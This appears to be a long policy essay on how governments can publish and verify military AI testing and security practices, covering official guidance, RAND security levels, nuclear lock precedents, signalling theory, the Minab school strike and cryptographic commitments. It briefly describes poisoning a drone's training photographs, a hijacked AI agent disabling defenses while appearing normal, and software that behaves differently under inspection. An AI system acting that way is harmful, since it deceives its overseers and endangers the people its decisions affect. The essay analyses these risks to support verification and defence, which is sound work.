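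The other worry is tampering with the system itself. Suppose someone altered the photographs used to train the invented navy's patrol drone so that it labeled one kind of ferry as a warship. The drone might still pass its trials if no such ferry appeared in them. If it later attacked one, the ferry's government would have to decide whether the navy had ordered the attack, made a mistake or lost control of the drone. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from the same five countries warn that corrupted training data can bias a system's decisions, and that a hijacked AI agent can act like a disloyal employee, disabling defenses while appearing to work normally.

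### What official guidance covers

Securing AI systems involves model weights, training data, suppliers, access, monitoring and the response to intrusions. Governments have published a good deal of advice on all six, most of it jointly. The United States and Britain began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. CISA (2023), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, aimed the guidelines mainly at companies that provide AI systems. Later documents cover narrower problems.

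The main joint advice on weights is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the four partner countries, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The agencies recommend keeping weights in an isolated store and hardening every program that can read them. Guidance on training data followed in May 2025. According to Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*, the guidance mainly covers flaws in the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning, and drift, in which old data no longer match a changed world.

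In March 2026, Australia revised its guidance on AI suppliers, which covers the data, models, software, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system. The new advice includes quarantining and testing data before fully adopting it, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the revision along with the original five countries, so companies in eight countries now get the same official advice.

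The May 2026 guidance on AI agents has the most detail on access and monitoring. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires. They also want operators to monitor an agent's internal steps as well as its output, and to keep agents from altering the logs. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

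The NSA, which helped write that last piece of advice, is a Pentagon agency, but the AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 includes a project for using AI agents in battle management. A foreign officer who read both documents could reasonably doubt that the American military follows its own agency's advice. The project may have unpublished protections, but the officer would have no way of knowing.

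The newest American document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They range from preparing for incidents to notifying the government and informing the public. NIST also maintains a classification of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, last revised in March 2025, which gives specialists in different countries a common vocabulary. In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a guide that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI.

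Europe has moved from advice on securing AI systems to a formal standard. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adapted a British code of practice into 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It issued them as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and announced the European Standard based on them, EN 304 223, in January 2026. An auditor can check a company against the standard's individual provisions, which is difficult with general advice.

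China's main civilian standards took effect on November 1, 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic requirements for generative AI services, and two companion standards cover training data (GB/T 45652-2025) and data labeling (GB/T 45674-2025). The 2024 document behind the basic requirements already instructed companies to reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or harmful, to separate the computers that train a model from those that serve the public, and to audit their code regularly. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the 5 percent limit is mostly meant to control a model's output, so it would not catch a few hundred doctored photographs of ferries in the training data.

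Nearly all of this guidance is written for companies and other organizations in general. A rival can learn from it what American or Chinese officials consider good security, but not which parts of the guidance their armed forces apply to a drone.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have favored a kind of openness since the nineteenth century, although publishing security rules may sound reckless. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in a French military journal that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it, as long as the key stayed secret. An army can quickly change a stolen key, but replacing a whole cipher system means retraining everyone who uses it.

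The Advanced Encryption Standard is the best-known modern example. NIST invited proposals in 1997, accepted 15 candidates, and let cryptographers around the world attack them in public. It chose a Belgian design in 2000. Anyone can read how the cipher works, including foreign intelligence services, but even its shortest key, at 128 bits, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 5 trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Publication also increased confidence in the cipher, because many people had tried to break it and failed.

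Some AI security measures still work when a thief knows about them. A government can reveal that it encrypts its weights, that two officers must approve any copying, and that every request goes through a small program that never releases the weights. If the design is sound, a thief who knows all this still lacks the key and the officers' approval. A physical cap on how fast data can leave the store would also slow a thief who knew about it. Frontier models take up terabytes, and at 1 gigabyte a day, removing a single terabyte would take 1,000 days. One gigabyte holds well over 100 million words of text, which should be plenty for a naval headquarters but might be far too little for a busy commercial service. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such caps work without hindering legitimate users.

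Unlike a cap, an alarm that responds to unusual activity could be evaded by someone who knew exactly what it treated as unusual. A detection threshold is therefore a little like a key, because its protection depends on secrecy, but the defender may not realize it has leaked. The same is true of guards' schedules and of the checks that screen training data for tampering.

The principle also fails for the model itself, because the recognizer has no short, replaceable key. Its strengths and weaknesses are spread through millions or billions of numbers. Someone who copies those numbers can study which ships it misidentifies, and the navy can respond only by retraining the recognizer, which takes much longer than changing a password.

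Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A researcher can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation, and nobody can replace it with a new version afterward. Laboratories therefore still have to rely on vetting and discretion to protect some of their secrets.

### Requirements in public, settings in private

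A government can usually publish what its security has to achieve and who checks it, but it should withhold details that would help an intruder plan an attack. The table applies this to the six areas, using the patrol drone as the example.

| Area | The navy could publish | The navy would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The kind of attacker the store must withstand, and the rule that two officers approve copying | The location of each copy and the configuration of the store |
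| Training data | Who must approve a source, and the requirement to check it for tampering | The photographs and the checks themselves |
| Suppliers | Minimum security requirements for every contractor | Suppliers of sensitive parts and their known weaknesses |
| Access | The vetting rules, and the rule that staff see only what their work requires | Names, credentials and exceptions |
| Monitoring | Which independent office reviews the logs, and how often | What sets off an alarm |
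| Response | Who takes charge, and how soon the navy warns other states | Unfixed flaws and open investigations |

Information about audits is particularly well suited to publication. The navy could name the auditors, explain whom they report to and what they may inspect, and state how long the drone's managers have to correct a serious fault. It could also publish the number of serious faults found two years earlier, provided it had fixed them all. Software companies already do something similar when they describe a flaw after releasing the fix. Unfixed flaws should stay secret, because describing them would help intruders more than anyone else.

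Published security rules can also reveal information useful to an adversary. A foreign spy service that reads that two officers must approve copying learns that one corrupt officer is not enough, which might discourage it or lead it to look for two. A published list of minimum requirements also shows what the navy does not require. These disclosures do little harm compared with giving away test results, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe, but a government publishing security rules for a dozen systems would want someone to check first what they reveal in combination.

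### RAND's five levels

Few foreign ministers will read an audit procedure, but a security rating is shorter. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that the protections would probably stop.

| Level | Should withstand | Some of the added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls, multifactor login | Not specified |
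| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Tightly limited access to weights, an insider-threat program | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A store with no network connection, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

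Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A government could then make a statement such as "If a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, we keep its weights at SL4 or higher." A rival would learn which models the government considers dangerous and whom it is trying to keep out, but not where the weights are stored or how the site is laid out.

A government's statement of its security level would be less precise than it looks, because two honest governments could give the same store of model weights different grades. RAND offered the levels as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder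 the best state hackers.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centers. A government that claimed SL5 could now cite published requirements, but it would still have to persuade others that it met them.

A rival could not confirm much of the claim from outside. The government may guard one copy of the weights well but forget another on a researcher's machine, and RAND lists less secure copies among the routes to theft. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the layers are independent. If each of eight layers had a 10 percent chance of failing independently, an attacker would get through all of them once in 100 million attempts. But if there were a 1 percent chance that one corrupt administrator could switch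 off all eight, the risk would be about 1 in 100, even though the published number of layers would be the same.

Honestly reporting a grade in the middle of the scale is also risky. A laboratory at SL3 has, by definition, prepared for criminals and insiders but not for the leading state hackers, so a government that announced this grade would be telling foreign intelligence services that they had a good chance of breaking in. It would probably say nothing instead, or publish the level it requires by some future date, and readers might guess why. States are therefore most likely to announce a high level, which is also the kind of claim that outsiders find hardest to check.

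The scale omits some things that matter to other states. It measures protection against theft and copying, not tampering, so even storing a model at SL5 gives little assurance that nobody has corrupted the patrol drone's training photographs. It also does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, which include many of China's best. For such models, released by companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, protecting the weights from theft matters only until release, as in the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

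### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for a government explaining its security to a rival concerns nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed coded locks called permissive action links. American weapons were then kept at allied bases in Europe, sometimes under light guard, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for them. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. He wanted the Soviet Union to take similar precautions.

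American officials had a self-interested reason to share the idea, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the cooperation partly to this shared interest in preventing accidental escalation. The early designs were so simple that Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, later said a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes of hearing the concept. The United States shared the concept but kept its codes secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's advice.

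Sharing became harder as the locks improved. Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead, so fully explaining the lock would have revealed something about the warhead itself. In the early 1990s, Chinese scientists asked Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for American help with older locks. They never received it, because American officials were unsure how to explain the technology without exposing their own weapons, and few politicians wanted to be seen helping the Chinese military after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

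### The exchanges with Russia and China

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left Russia with thousands of nuclear weapons and barely enough money to pay the people guarding them. The United States spent heavily on securing and dismantling the weapons, mainly through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. In December 1994 the two governments also signed an agreement on a smaller, more technical program, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, under which weapons scientists from both countries worked together until 2005.

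American and Russian scientists discussed how to protect storage buildings, how to dismantle warheads safely, and how to show that Russia was reducing its arsenal. One project helped Russian engineers build an automated system to track the location and condition of their weapons, which was delicate because it involved equipment connected to the warheads. The Americans did not hand over their own designs, but they could say when a Russian idea was unpromising, which saved their colleagues time without revealing how the American system worked. It helped that many of the scientists already knew each other from earlier joint work.

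The program with China was far smaller, with a budget equivalent to about 2.2 full-time employees. Robert Einhorn, an American diplomat, proposed it in July 1994. The participants came from the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), China's nuclear weapons academy and a civilian atomic energy institute in Beijing. Both governments approved the topics in advance. The Americans also ran background checks on their visitors, decided which parts of the laboratories the visitors could enter, and coached their own staff on deflecting sensitive questions.

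Most of the work was about guarding and counting nuclear material so that nobody could steal it unnoticed. Sandia held a two-week workshop in Beijing in 1997 on designing protection for storage sites, and a second workshop in 1998 covered where to place cameras, gauges and alarms. The scientists also wrote a shared glossary to avoid misunderstandings. A senior Sandia scientist recalled that Chinese colleagues had confused permissive action links with a different safety technique.

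In 1998 the two sides built a demonstration storage site at the Beijing institute. The Americans supplied metal detectors, cameras, electronic locks and a barcode system for tracking containers. The Chinese supplied the building, the fences and instruments that identify nuclear material without opening its container. Both sides seemed pleased and planned to apply the methods at a working nuclear fuel plant.

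Each side held back what it most wanted to protect. The Americans excluded weapon designs, and the locks were not up for discussion. The Chinese institute that ran nuclear tests declined a joint experiment on detecting underground explosions. The experiment was about monitoring a test ban, but its measurements might have let the Americans calculate the size of past Chinese tests from old earthquake records, which would have revealed something about Chinese warheads.

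The China program ended because of a spying scandal in Washington. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox completed a secret report in January 1999 and published an edited version in May. The committee accused China of stealing designs for advanced American warheads and described the laboratory exchanges as an opening for espionage. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 offenses and kept him in jail for nine months, then dropped all but one of the charges. Several specialists at Stanford University published a detailed critique of the Cox report in 1999, after the program had ended. There is no good public evidence that the exchange leaked weapon secrets. The program might have ended even without the scandal, because American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

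The results were modest. Chinese scientists learned methods that probably improved the protection of some nuclear material, but China could not afford to install the equipment everywhere, and the fuel plant project never took place. Private exchanges like this are also politically fragile, because critics can imagine almost anything about what happened in the laboratory. If the invented navy instead posts its audit rules on a website, a suspicious legislator can read exactly what the rival received. However, a foreign engineer cannot learn from a document that a particular idea is a dead end.

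### Limits of the nuclear comparison

If a container of plutonium is stolen, a careful count will show that it is missing, and the thief still has to carry it across a border to get it abroad. A thief can copy model weights while leaving the originals in place, then send the copy abroad in hours. Counting and tracking are therefore less useful for securing AI, and security depends more on preventing the first copy from leaving.

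The nuclear exchanges also dealt with a threat from third parties. American and Russian scientists both feared terrorists and smugglers, so neither had to accuse the other. With AI, the rival is often the suspected thief. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of improperly copying the abilities of American models by training on huge numbers of their answers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Although this kind of copying doesn't involve stealing model weights, the accusation makes a friendly seminar on protecting weights hard to imagine, because American officials would wonder whether Chinese participants had come to learn how to secure models or how to steal them.

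Another difference is that governments owned the weapons and laboratories in the 1990s and could decide what to reveal about them. Today companies hold the most capable models, so a government that announces a security level for them is partly vouching for a company's security. The guards of the 1990s also had decades of experience with fences, seals and inventories, while specialists still disagree about what would keep the best state hackers away from a model.

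In one respect, AI security practices are easier to share than AI testing practices. A navy that copies a rival's rules for testing drones in haze may end up with a deadlier drone, while copying the rival's rules for protecting model weights would make its own weights harder to steal without making the drone deadlier. Chinese companies can already read all the joint guidance for free, and the governments that wrote it presumably knew that when they published it.

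Intelligence officials who rely on access to foreign computers may object to publishing even general security advice. The NSA helps Americans protect their computers, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a Chinese laboratory that took the agency's advice would be harder to spy on. The US government would then be less likely to have warning of a stolen or tampered model, or to find out how the laboratory tests its systems. However, the same advice might keep criminals from obtaining a dangerous model.

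## How a rival can judge whether published practice is real

A foreign officer who reads the invented navy's rule about 2,995 trials cannot tell from it whether the navy ran them, because a careless navy could have copied the same rule from a statistics textbook. Social scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in job applications and threats of war, and much of what they found applies to testing manuals.

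### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not, and has reasons to lie about them. A weak government gains by seeming strong, and its claims of strength can be cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. A rival has good reason to discount such statements.

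Cheap talk can convey information when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Two navies that hope to avoid collisions can believe each other about which radio channel they monitor, because neither gains by lying. But a navy that skips its tests gains a lot by appearing careful, so a navy's general assurances about testing deserve less trust.

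A costly signal is an act or statement that a state without the claimed quality would find expensive or hard to imitate. In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways of sending one. A government can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example by moving an army to a border. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to be penalized later if it backs down, as a president does by making a public promise. Building a test range for drones sinks costs. Publishing the 2,995-trial rule ties the navy's hands a little, because a company that lost the drone contract can complain if the winner's recognizer enters service after 300 trials. The American directive is a weaker signal than the same text would be in law, because a Pentagon board can waive its requirements.

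Fearon was mainly interested in threats, but Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a state that prefers cooperation can show this by taking a step that would hurt it if the other side took advantage. The step has to be risky enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but small enough for a cooperative state to survive if it has misjudged its rival. The classic example is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

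High effort alone does not make a good signal. A careful navy and a careless one would need about the same effort to write a 600-page manual. But suppose a navy announces the dates and location of its fog trials. If it was going to hold them anyway, the announcement takes very little extra effort, while a navy with no trials would have to send out ships and drones to stage them in view of its rival's satellites.

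Testing also differs from Kydd's problem, which concerned motives. A navy can sincerely want safe drones and still test them badly, and its manual may not reveal this. The rival therefore has to judge the navy's competence as well as its honesty.

### What publication and silence imply

Bayes' rule shows how far a document should change a rival's mind. Suppose the rival starts out thinking that there is a 0.5 chance that a state tests carefully. Careful states publish a general testing manual 80 percent of the time, and careless ones 60 percent. When a manual appears, the rival's estimate becomes

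(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

Now suppose the manual includes details that outsiders can check, such as the dates of the fog trials, and that careful states supply such details 60 percent of the time and careless ones only 10 percent. All these percentages are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Disclosure | Careful states that publish it | Careless states that publish it | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
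|---|---|---|---|---|
| General manual | 80% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Checkable detail | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Publishing a general manual barely raises a rival's estimate that a state is careful, but not publishing one lowers it a fair amount, because most states publish one whether or not they are careful. This may be one reason so many defense ministries issue principles that contain nothing to check. Withholding checkable detail lowers the estimate about as much as not publishing a manual, even though 40 percent of careful states withhold it.

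Publishing a manual without checkable detail can make a rival trust a state less than publishing nothing would. If every state that supplies checkable detail also publishes a manual, then 20 percent of careful states and 50 percent of careless ones publish the manual alone. The rival's estimate of the probability that a state is careful then falls to 0.29 if it sees only a manual, compared with 0.33 if the state publishes nothing. This would happen only once rivals had come to expect detail, and hardly any government now provides it for military AI.

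The rival's starting belief also matters. A rival who gives the state only a 0.1 chance of being careful would move to 0.13 after reading the general manual and to 0.40 after reading the checkable detail. Even good evidence would leave this rival thinking the state was probably careless, though much less sure of it.

Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design*, expects openness to spread, because each state that reports on its military AI puts pressure on those that don't "to show they have nothing to hide". The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made an extreme version of this argument in 1981. If disclosure has no drawbacks and nobody can fake it, the best have a reason to disclose, then the next best, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Military disclosure does have drawbacks, so a state's silence is harder to interpret.

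### Evidence to set beside the document

Careless states publish checkable detail less often, mainly because someone might check it and find it false. The rival therefore needs independent evidence, and budgets are a good first source. A navy that requires thousands of trials at sea has to pay for boats, fuel and crews. If it has budgeted only enough for two weeks of sailing, it probably isn't following its published rule.

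Staffing can reveal the same kind of gap. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian deaths that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Hegseth had polled top commanders about cutting it, and all of them wanted to keep it intact, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. A foreign officer who knew only the 2022 strategy would have badly overestimated American precautions. (The Pentagon was considering a partial restoration by August 2026.)

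Legislators and auditors can see records that foreigners can't. *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026) describes a warning from Congress that the administration might be breaking the law. But politicians often have partisan reasons to criticize a defense secretary, so an auditor's report is usually better evidence. A ministry's own admission that a weapon failed its tests may be better still, since the ministry had good reason not to disclose it.

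Contracts show what a government asked its suppliers to do. If the drone contract requires the company to hand over its training images and every failed trial, the navy's testers have at least some evidence to work from. Cancelled weapons are even more informative. After spending about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985 because it had done poorly in tests. A careless military would be unlikely to give up that much money just to make its testers look strict. If no weapon in a country has ever failed a test, its tests are easy unless its engineers are superb.

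A rival can combine several pieces of evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose a rival estimates the probability that a state is careful at 0.5, then finds a fact that is twice as likely to turn up if the state is careful as if it is not. That fact raises the estimate to 0.67, and a second independent fact of the same strength raises it to 0.8. But if a budget document and a newspaper article both rely on one press release, the second adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 0.67.

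### States without a free press

In a country with no independent auditors or investigative reporters, a careless military runs less risk in publishing false detail. If careless states there publish false detail 40 percent of the time instead of 10, a rival's estimate that the practice is real rises only to 0.60 after reading the published detail, instead of 0.86. A government that controls the news therefore makes its own honest statements less persuasive.

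China's silence is also less informative. If secrecy means that just 15 percent of careful states and 2.5 percent of careless ones publish checkable detail, then silence lowers the estimated probability that a state is careful from 0.5 to only 0.47. An American analyst should therefore not apply the table's figure of 0.31 to China.

The rival then has to rely more on what it can see for itself. In 2021 commercial satellites photographed outlines of American warships at a range in China's Taklamakan desert, which told outsiders that the Chinese military practices against realistic shapes but not how often its software identifies them correctly. Researchers at CSET found 343 AI-related contracts among Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. In July 2023 the department that oversees weapons purchases asked the public to report corruption going back to October 2017, so a foreign reader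 could reasonably wonder whether some suppliers had bought their test certificates.

A government that doesn't answer to voters or courts also finds it harder to tie its own hands. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that some authoritarian leaders face punishment for breaking public promises, because powerful insiders can remove them. Those insiders might punish a leader for backing down in a crisis, but they seem less likely to punish one for letting the navy run 300 trials instead of 2,995.

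To convince a rival, a closed state will probably need methods that don't depend on domestic critics, such as inviting foreign witnesses. Open states need these methods too, because a free press doesn't guarantee that the military will explain its failures.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175. American officials have said in preliminary findings that the United States was responsible.

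The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website. A preliminary inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security.

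In a July letter, 25 Senate Democrats summarized press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school (U.S. Senate, 2026). The analyst had recorded this in a tool that did not feed into the main target database, and others later reviewed the site several times without correcting the database. Three people told CNN that officials had also ignored the targeting software's alerts to recheck old intelligence. The officials did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

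AI's role is still disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had looked into whether any AI models or data programs were to blame. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

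Bloomberg's later account, which EconoTimes summarizes, described a larger role for Maven. People involved in the internal review said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, since Maven may have passed on a human error faster than the staff could catch it, but outsiders can't confirm that without the Pentagon's findings.

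The Pentagon has released none of them. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April, according to the California television station KEYT. In June the Associated Press (2026) reported that senators wanted to withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until Congress received unredacted reports on the strike and other cases of civilian harm. In October Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on November 3. The findings were still secret on November 26, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case.

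The Minab strike does not show that the Pentagon broke its directive on autonomous weapons, because by most accounts people approved the target, and the directive's reviews don't cover software that recommends targets to people. Foreign readers may not have noticed how much the directive leaves out, but the strike has made this much more obvious.

A good test of Maven might not have prevented the strike either. Testers usually score software against a list of correct answers, and if that list had come from the military's own database, they would have counted the school as a correctly identified military target. They would have found the error only by comparing the database with recent photographs of the site. The invented navy's rule has the same weakness, since someone has to decide which of the 2,995 vessels are civilian. But the 2024 white paper's advice to check whether operators can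 really supervise a system is relevant to the excessive trust that Bloomberg's sources described.

Suppose a rival read the United States' general rules and estimated a 0.57 chance that it tests carefully. Careful militaries also make terrible mistakes, especially in a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions by May. If a careful military had a 20 percent chance of a strike like this one and a careless military 50 percent, the estimate would fall to 0.35. Nine months without a published explanation should lower it further, to 0.21 if careful militaries would withhold one for that long 40 percent of the time and careless ones 80 percent. These percentages are guesses, and a government may delay a report for reasons unrelated to its testing, such as an election. But a prompt and frank report could have restored some of the rival's confidence.

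In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Pentagon released an edited inquiry report within seven weeks. Four years later, journalists established that the ship had been in Iranian waters, a fact the public report had obscured. A rival therefore needs to check even a report that is released promptly.

The press coverage of Minab also works slightly in America's favor. Foreigners know about the analyst's 2019 remark because American officials talked to American reporters. If a Chinese missile hit a school, outsiders might learn little beyond what satellites photographed. After Minab, a rival could reasonably think worse of American precautions and still be more confident that it would hear about the next failure. However, another U.S. Senate (2026) letter asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for raising doubts about a target.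 A member of Congress had to ask, so a foreign officer probably could not have found the answer in a published manual.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Few of the documents governments publish about testing AI let a rival find that out.

### Supporting a claim without exposing the system

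A government can add its own evidence to a published rule. Marijan suggests inviting foreign experts to watch a demonstration of a defensive AI system, and having a neutral body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross host and assess states' reports. The table shows what the navy could prove about its drone with five such methods.

| Method | What the rival can conclude | What stays uncertain |
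|---|---|---|
| Witnessed demonstration | The drone did this on that day, in that weather | How often it fails, especially in conditions the navy avoided |
| Shared reference test | The recognizer got this score on images both sides accept | How it performs at sea, and whether engineers trained it for the test |
| Confidential briefing | The navy's engineers can answer an expert's questions | Whether the answers are true |
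| Delayed release | How the navy says it tested a drone it has since retired | Whether the records are complete, and whether testing is still as strict |
| Cryptographic commitment | The test plan existed on a certain date and has not changed | Whether the navy followed the plan |

Demonstrations are persuasive to watch but provide weak statistical evidence. If the drone correctly labels all 20 fishing boats in a demonstration for foreign officers, they can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 14 percent. They would learn more by choosing the boats and the weather themselves, but the navy would worry that they were looking for weaknesses.

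The two sides could run a reference test in a third country. The rival would bring images that the navy had never seen, the navy would bring its recognizer on a locked computer, and the host would report only the final score. This would prevent the navy from training on the images. In a confidential briefing, a skilled questioner can find out whether the navy's engineers understand their failures, which nobody can learn from a score, but the public and other states learn nothing.

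The least familiar of these methods is the cryptographic commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With the common function SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file changes it completely. The navy would proceed as follows:

1. It writes its test plan and adds a long random number at the end.
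2. It computes the hash and publishes it before the trials, somewhere that other governments can keep a copy.
3. It runs the trials.
4. It later publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

If the hashes match, the navy did not rewrite the plan after seeing the results, because finding two different plans with the same hash would take about 3.4 × 10^38 attempts. The random number is necessary because test plans are partly predictable. If a plan were a standard form with three blanks and 100 possible entries for each, a rival could otherwise hash all one million versions within seconds and see which one matched.

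The navy could still cheat by publishing the hashes of ten test plans and later revealing only the one that made the drone look good. To guard against this, it should number its commitments and agree to reveal every plan. It could also commit to a strict plan and never carry it out.

After the trials, the navy makes a second commitment by publishing a separate hash for each of the 2,995 records, with a random number included in each. The rival then picks 59 records at random, and the navy has to reveal them. If at least 5 percent of the records were missing or visibly false, the rival would have about a 95 percent chance of finding one. The navy would have revealed only 2 percent of its images. The rival would have to recognize a false record by looking at it, so the check wouldn't catch a skillful forgery.

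The navy could in principle reveal even less by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. It might prove that a committed recognizer made no errors on a committed set of images without showing either. This requires a lot of computation for large models, and the proof would not show that the images were realistic or correctly labeled.

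### The tested drone and the fielded drone

None of these methods shows that the recognizer in the trials is the one in the navy's drones. Volkswagen exploited a similar gap for years. Software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them, so the cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving the cars.

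The navy could publish a hash of the software it tested and let an inspector hash the software on a drone at its base. But a dishonest navy could store the tested version on the drone for inspection and run another. The inspector would need hardware that reliably reports what is running, and would have to trust whoever made that hardware. Even an honest navy would update its software often, and each update produces a new hash. The rival can't tell from the hash whether the engineers fixed a fault or removed a safeguard.

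The navy's rival wants to know that no untested drones are in service, but it can't establish that by checking only the drones it is shown. Suppose 1 in 100 of the navy's drones carries untested software. An inspector who examines 50 drones at random has about a 39 percent chance of finding one. The chance drops to zero if the navy keeps the untested drones at a base the inspector doesn't know about.

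Daley discusses this difficulty for large AI training runs, where each government would want to know that the other had not conducted any in secret. He concludes that "we will not prove the negative" and thinks states should aim instead to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. How much doubt to accept is partly a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science of telling explosions from earthquakes. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

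The navy's rival would face the same choice over how many trial records to open. Opening 59 would probably reveal at least one false record if 5 percent were false, but it would take 299 if only 1 percent were. Statistics can't determine which sample is large enough. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that checking is useless. The other side then demands more access, and the state being checked becomes more afraid of spying and restricts access further. A navy that publishes voluntarily can refuse the next demand, but critics in the rival state will then cite the refusal.

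Daley suggests giving some of the more sensitive technical work to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. For the drone, it could compare software versions and report that it had found no unexplained differences in the drones it was allowed to see. That is much weaker than saying none existed, but it would still be more than any government now offers its rivals.

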